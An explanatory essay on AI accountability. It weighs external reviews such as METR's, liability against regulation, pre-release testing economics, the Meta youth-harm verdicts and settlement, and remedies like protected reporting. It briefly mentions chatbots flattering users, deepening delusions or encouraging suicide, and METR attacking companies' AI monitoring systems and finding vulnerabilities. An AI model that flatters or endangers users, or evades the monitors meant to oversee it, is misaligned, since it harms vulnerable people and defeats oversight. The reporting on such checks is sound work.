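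Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, objects to relying on that kind of trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too young for auditors to check a company against settled standards. In accounting, an auditor's brief opinion is useful because everyone broadly agrees on how to count money. To develop similar standards for AI, other researchers need to see the evidence.

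SE Gyges (2026) is a harsher critic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with such close ties.

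The criticism about authority is correct. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR is still some check, since it published a finding that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold. It also tested the companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them, at Anthropic in March and, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI in October. Each exercise lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

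The scope of METR's reviews may be a bigger limitation for people harmed by chatbots. The reviews cover automated research, sabotage and agents that escape control. An embedded team with access to customers' conversations could study how often a chatbot deepens users' delusions, but neither company has announced that METR will do this.

Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), because the missing material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

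Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity doesn't rule out showing the report to a committee in private. American judges reason similarly when they issue protective orders.

Anthropic has some reason to hesitate, because a British committee can choose to publish what it receives. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. It published about 250 pages of them because it thought the public interest justified doing so. A company that gives secrets to a committee in confidence has less protection than it would in court, where a judge can punish a lawyer for leaking them, because the committee answers mainly to Parliament.

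## How the prospect of exposure changes what companies look for

A company that expects outsiders to eventually read its records has a reason to look for flaws now, because it may have to pay for the ones it misses. It also has a reason not to look, because a study that finds a flaw can later prove that the company knew about it.

### Shavell's four factors

Economists have long compared two ways of preventing accidents. Officials can set and enforce safety rules in advance (regulation), or courts can make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards (liability). In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors that affect which works better: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

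The factors lead to different conclusions for different AI harms. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts for months and he kills himself. Suppose in another case a criminal uses a model to break into a power company's network.

A chatbot's developer has the logs, so it knows more than any official about what the chatbot tells people in distress. That is a reason to rely on liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the company. There is a case for checking a model's hacking ability before release, because governments may know more than developers about how attackers work, and British testers have found ways past safeguards that the developers' own searches missed.

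A large developer can pay damages for a death, but a small one may not be able to. Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 while lawsuits against it were still open. An attack that cut off a region's electricity could cost more than the developer is worth. A company worth $2 billion loses $2 billion whether it causes $2 billion or $20 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.

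In both cases, the AI company has a high chance of escaping a lawsuit, which is an argument for regulation. The family may never find the chats, and the power company may never learn who attacked it, let alone which model helped.

Lawsuits cost less to administer than regulation, because courts examine a company's behaviour only after someone has been hurt. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts can therefore examine each case in more detail than a regulator would. The saving is larger for chatbots than for models that need a government hacking test, because there are many chatbot apps to inspect and their makers update them often. Only a few models are good enough at hacking to need such a test.

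Knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit therefore all favour advance review for the cyberattack. Lawsuits would still cost less to run, but not by much when so few models need testing. For the suicide, some factors favour review and others favour lawsuits. American practice roughly follows this division, with government testers concentrating on hacking and weapons and families going to court. But if only one bereaved family in ten finds the chats and wins, the developer pays for only a tenth of the harm. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that using both methods together is generally better than relying on either alone.

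### When a check before release pays

The value of one check before release depends on four numbers:

- p, the chance that the model has a certain flaw
- d, the chance that the check finds the flaw if it exists
- h, the harm the flaw would do each week
- L, the number of weeks until someone would otherwise find and fix it

If the developer fixes what it finds, the check is worth its cost when

p × d × h × L > cost

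Suppose p is 5%, d is 40%, h is $10 million and L is 26 weeks (invented figures). Then

0.05 × 0.4 × $10 million × 26 = $5.2 million

A check is worth running if it costs $3 million but not if it costs $6 million. The cost includes any launch delay, which may be far more expensive than the testers' time.

Each week that faster discovery takes off L lowers the value of the check by $200,000:

| Time until someone would otherwise fix the flaw | Value of the check |
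|---|---|
| 52 weeks | $10.4 million |
| 26 weeks | $5.2 million |
| 4 weeks | $800,000 |
| 4 days | about $114,000 |

The duration in the last row is roughly how long OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update lasted. A developer with good monitoring can therefore reasonably spend less on testing for flaws that users will notice at once. Flaws that nobody notices last much longer, but testers are also likely to miss them. If d falls to 5% and L rises to 208 weeks, or four years, the check is again worth $5.2 million.

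The formula doesn't work when harm happens quickly and no one can undo it. If a flaw would allow a single attack costing $2 billion on the day of release, L doesn't matter, and the check is worth 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, however good the monitoring is. Publishing a model's weights causes a similar problem, because the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Even the harm from an ordinary chatbot flaw is partly irreversible, since a fix made after the first death protects only later users.

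### What the company gains or loses

The $5.2 million is the check's benefit to everyone. A company with a 10% chance of having to pay for the harm can expect to gain only $520,000 from the check, so it wouldn't spend $600,000 on one. If families and reporters raised that chance to 30% by getting better at tracing harm, the check would be worth $1.56 million to the company, which would then have a reason to pay for it.

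The calculation changes if the company expects to leave some flaws in place. That is a realistic possibility with AI, because a test can reveal a tendency that nobody knows how to remove. Suppose the company would fix only half the flaws it found. The check would then be worth $780,000 to it, which is still more than the cost. But there would also be a 1% chance that the company ended up with a written record of a flaw it had knowingly released. If that record had a 30% chance of reaching a jury and would then add $100 million to the damages, its expected cost would be

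0.01 × 0.3 × $100 million = $300,000

This reduces the value of the check to $480,000, so the company would no longer run it. A company that fixed everything it found would have no such record and would still gain $1.56 million. The penalty for knowing therefore discourages testing most when the company doubts that it can or will act on the result.

The risk of losing customers can also make a company careful. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability may add little to the safety of many widely sold products, since companies already fear losing sales and often have to meet safety regulations. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that harms a few vulnerable people in private, because most customers will never hear about the harm.

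### The verdicts against Meta

Two juries decided against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. The cases were about social media apps, but they show what can happen when a technology company's research on its users reaches a court.

On 24 March a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. According to PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, jurors worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly known and failed to disclose, such as how common content about teen suicide was. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the lawsuit brought by the young woman who had settled with Snap and TikTok in January. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes 70%. Euronews (2026) reports that the jury found each company had known its platform could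 be dangerous for minors and had not adequately warned them.

Some of the evidence of what Meta knew came from its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes an internal report from July 2020, "Child Safety State of Play", which listed weaknesses in Instagram such as how hard it was to report disappearing videos. Other documents revealed a policy under which people could report an account 16 times for predatory behaviour before Meta banned it.

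A competitor that had never written a child safety report would have had none to hand over. It would still have faced some legal risk, because negligence law also covers dangers a company should have known about. But a plaintiff who can prove actual knowledge has a much better chance of winning punitive damages. These made up half of the Los Angeles award, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, which also considers what the verdicts could mean for an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI.

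The verdicts don't show that Meta would have been safer without research. In a CNBC article quoted on a blog by Currier, Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, says the damaging findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public. If Meta had published the findings, it would have been much harder to accuse it of hiding them. New Mexico also had evidence from outside the company. State agents opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received, CBS News reports. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports that the state also used research from a centre affiliated with New York University.

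### Have companies cut research?

The best evidence that exposure discourages research also comes from Meta. CNBC reports that the company began clamping down on its research teams after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health, according to recently unredacted court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. In July 2026 a former engineering director, Arturo Béjar, told a Tennessee jury that Meta had restricted access to one of its largest studies of harm to young Instagram users, even inside the company (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*).

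A Meta data analyst gave the same jury a more sympathetic reason for secrecy. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, he said the leak had shown him that the public would misinterpret such research. That is a fair worry about some studies, because an app may not be the cause even if one teenager in ten tells a survey that it makes them feel worse. But the worry is a reason to publish the methods along with the results, and the New Mexico jury had to decide what Meta should have disclosed regardless of that risk.

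Meta's clampdown began years before the verdicts, so they can't have caused it. Bad press may have worried managers more than lawsuits did.

AI developers have so far not followed Meta in cutting back research on their products' effects. CNBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in such research after Meta's cuts began. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued. Both companies' system cards from the summer of 2026, a few months after the verdicts, included poor results on self-harm tests. A company mainly afraid of juries would have dropped those tests early.

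This evidence has a gap, because outsiders can't see a study that a manager declined to fund. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that legal risk may make some leaders less willing to support research on harm to users. That prediction is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet that it has come true at AI companies.

### What lawsuits force out

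The law professor Wendy Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer, at least where manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge the danger. A regulator won't write a rule against a danger it doesn't know about, but an injured person has a strong reason to look for one, and a court can make the company hand over its files.

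The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth* gives the example of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of American women in the 1970s. Lawsuits revealed information that helped lead to a 1976 law in which Congress gave the FDA power to review medical devices before their makers could sell them.

The states' case against Meta also supports Wagner. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the case relied heavily on internal research obtained through discovery. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that when a case brought by four states went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August, jurors heard of one document that said young users "are the best ones" and another that described teenagers as "hooked".

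But a court can't order a company to produce a study it never carried out. Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their own products. Plaintiffs need that research to allege in a complaint that the product caused the harm, and without it a judge may dismiss the case before discovery begins. Lawsuits are therefore much better at exposing what a company already knows than at making it find out more.

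Settlements limit even that. The Oakland trial was due to last until October, but Meta settled after little more than a week, denying the allegations. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates from the signed documents that Meta agreed to pay up to about $17.2 billion. The agreement also ended the Tennessee trial, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, so neither jury gave a verdict on the research it had heard about.

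### Required testing

The most direct answer to deliberate ignorance is to make every company run the same tests, so that none can gain an advantage over its competitors by not looking. The Meta settlement requires one such test, of how often the company's age checks mistake a teenager for an adult. Within a year, any method Meta licenses from another company must make that mistake for no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 or 17. An accredited outside tester must measure the error rate every year, including by demographic group.

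Meta can't avoid learning these numbers, but they won't show how its apps affect the teenagers whose ages it gets right. Required tests cover only what officials thought to ask about, and a company worried about lawsuits may decide not to study anything else. California's SB 53 leaves developers more choice about what to study. Ziosi and her colleagues describe the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management while allowing officials to verify their claims. If a company never studies whether its chatbot deepens delusions, officials will have no claim about that to verify.

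### Protected reporting

Another approach is to stop punishing companies for what they find. A developer would report a flaw to a regulator, and plaintiffs couldn't use the report against it in court.

Other industries have similar arrangements. Since 1976, American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days have usually been able to avoid a fine or suspension, unless the mistake involved a crime or an accident. A 2005 federal law keeps certain hospital analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits, but patients can still obtain their own medical records. US evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent, so a company can repair a product without conceding the case.

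A version for chatbots could protect a developer's study of how often its model encourages self-harm but leave the conversations open to discovery. The regulator would learn of the problem early, perhaps before any family sued. A family that sued could still prove what the chatbot wrote to their son, but might not be able to prove that the company had measured the problem a year earlier and done nothing. Under a broad enough rule, the New Mexico jury might never have seen the "Child Safety State of Play" report.

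Companies would also be tempted to send every embarrassing document through the protected channel. The law could reduce this risk by protecting only studies that a developer reports promptly, and by ending the protection if the developer hasn't fixed the flaw or warned users within, say, 90 days. That would keep most of the incentive to test, since a company that acted on its findings would have little to fear.

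### Legal shelter

A legal shelter would protect companies from some or all lawsuits if their models had passed a review. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that the risk of a mistaken verdict discourages companies from making useful things. If society gains more from an innovation than its maker does, it can be worth assessing the danger in advance and setting a standard. They conclude that meeting the standard should block lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.

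A shelter from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to submit their models and cooperate with reviewers. But it would also block legal discovery, so the flaws that the review missed would be the hardest to uncover later. Under a complete shelter, people harmed by a failure too rare for tests to catch could not use a court to find out what went wrong.

Makers of medical devices already have this kind of protection. The Dalkon Shield scandal came to light partly through lawsuits and led to the 1976 law, which also limits the requirements that states can place on devices. In 2008 the US Supreme Court read that limit as barring most state-law damages claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review, so the law now prevents many similar lawsuits. Cahoy (2007), writing about incentives to produce safety information on medical products, regarded the FDA's support for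 blocking such claims, along with other regulatory changes, as effective but second-best.

More would come to light if the legal protection were narrower. It could cover only the subjects that reviewers had tested, so that passing a test on hacking would give no protection in a case about suicide. It could also lapse if the developer had withheld anything from the reviewers. American developers couldn't currently qualify even for this narrower protection, because the government doesn't award a pass in its voluntary tests.

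### Independent investigators

An outside investigator can look into questions that a company would rather leave alone. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on the cause of air crashes, but federal law bars anyone from using its report in a suit for damages. Families can still use the investigators' factual reports. Airlines therefore can't keep the cause secret, and they have less reason to treat the board as an opponent in court. An AI board could work the same way after a death or a breach if someone reported the event to it and it had the power to demand logs.

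The auditor in the Meta settlement is a weaker version of the same idea. Meta and a committee of attorneys general had until late October to choose the auditor together. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the auditor can interview staff and examine raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it. Meta can withhold documents covered by legal privilege but has to describe what it has withheld. Companies sometimes have lawyers commission sensitive research so they can claim this privilege.

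The auditor's task is to check whether Meta is keeping its promises, which is narrower than measuring how much harm its apps do. Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that someone independent should measure what young people experience. The public will get a non-confidential summary of each final report, and the first was still more than a year away when the settlement took effect. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, thinks parents are unlikely to see the underlying data.

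Meta's announcement of the settlement also described an independent foundation that would study teenagers' well-being using data from users who consent. The foundation could have produced research that Meta neither controlled nor had to commission. PPC Land found no mention of it in the signed agreement or the court's judgment, so the states can't use either document to make Meta create it.
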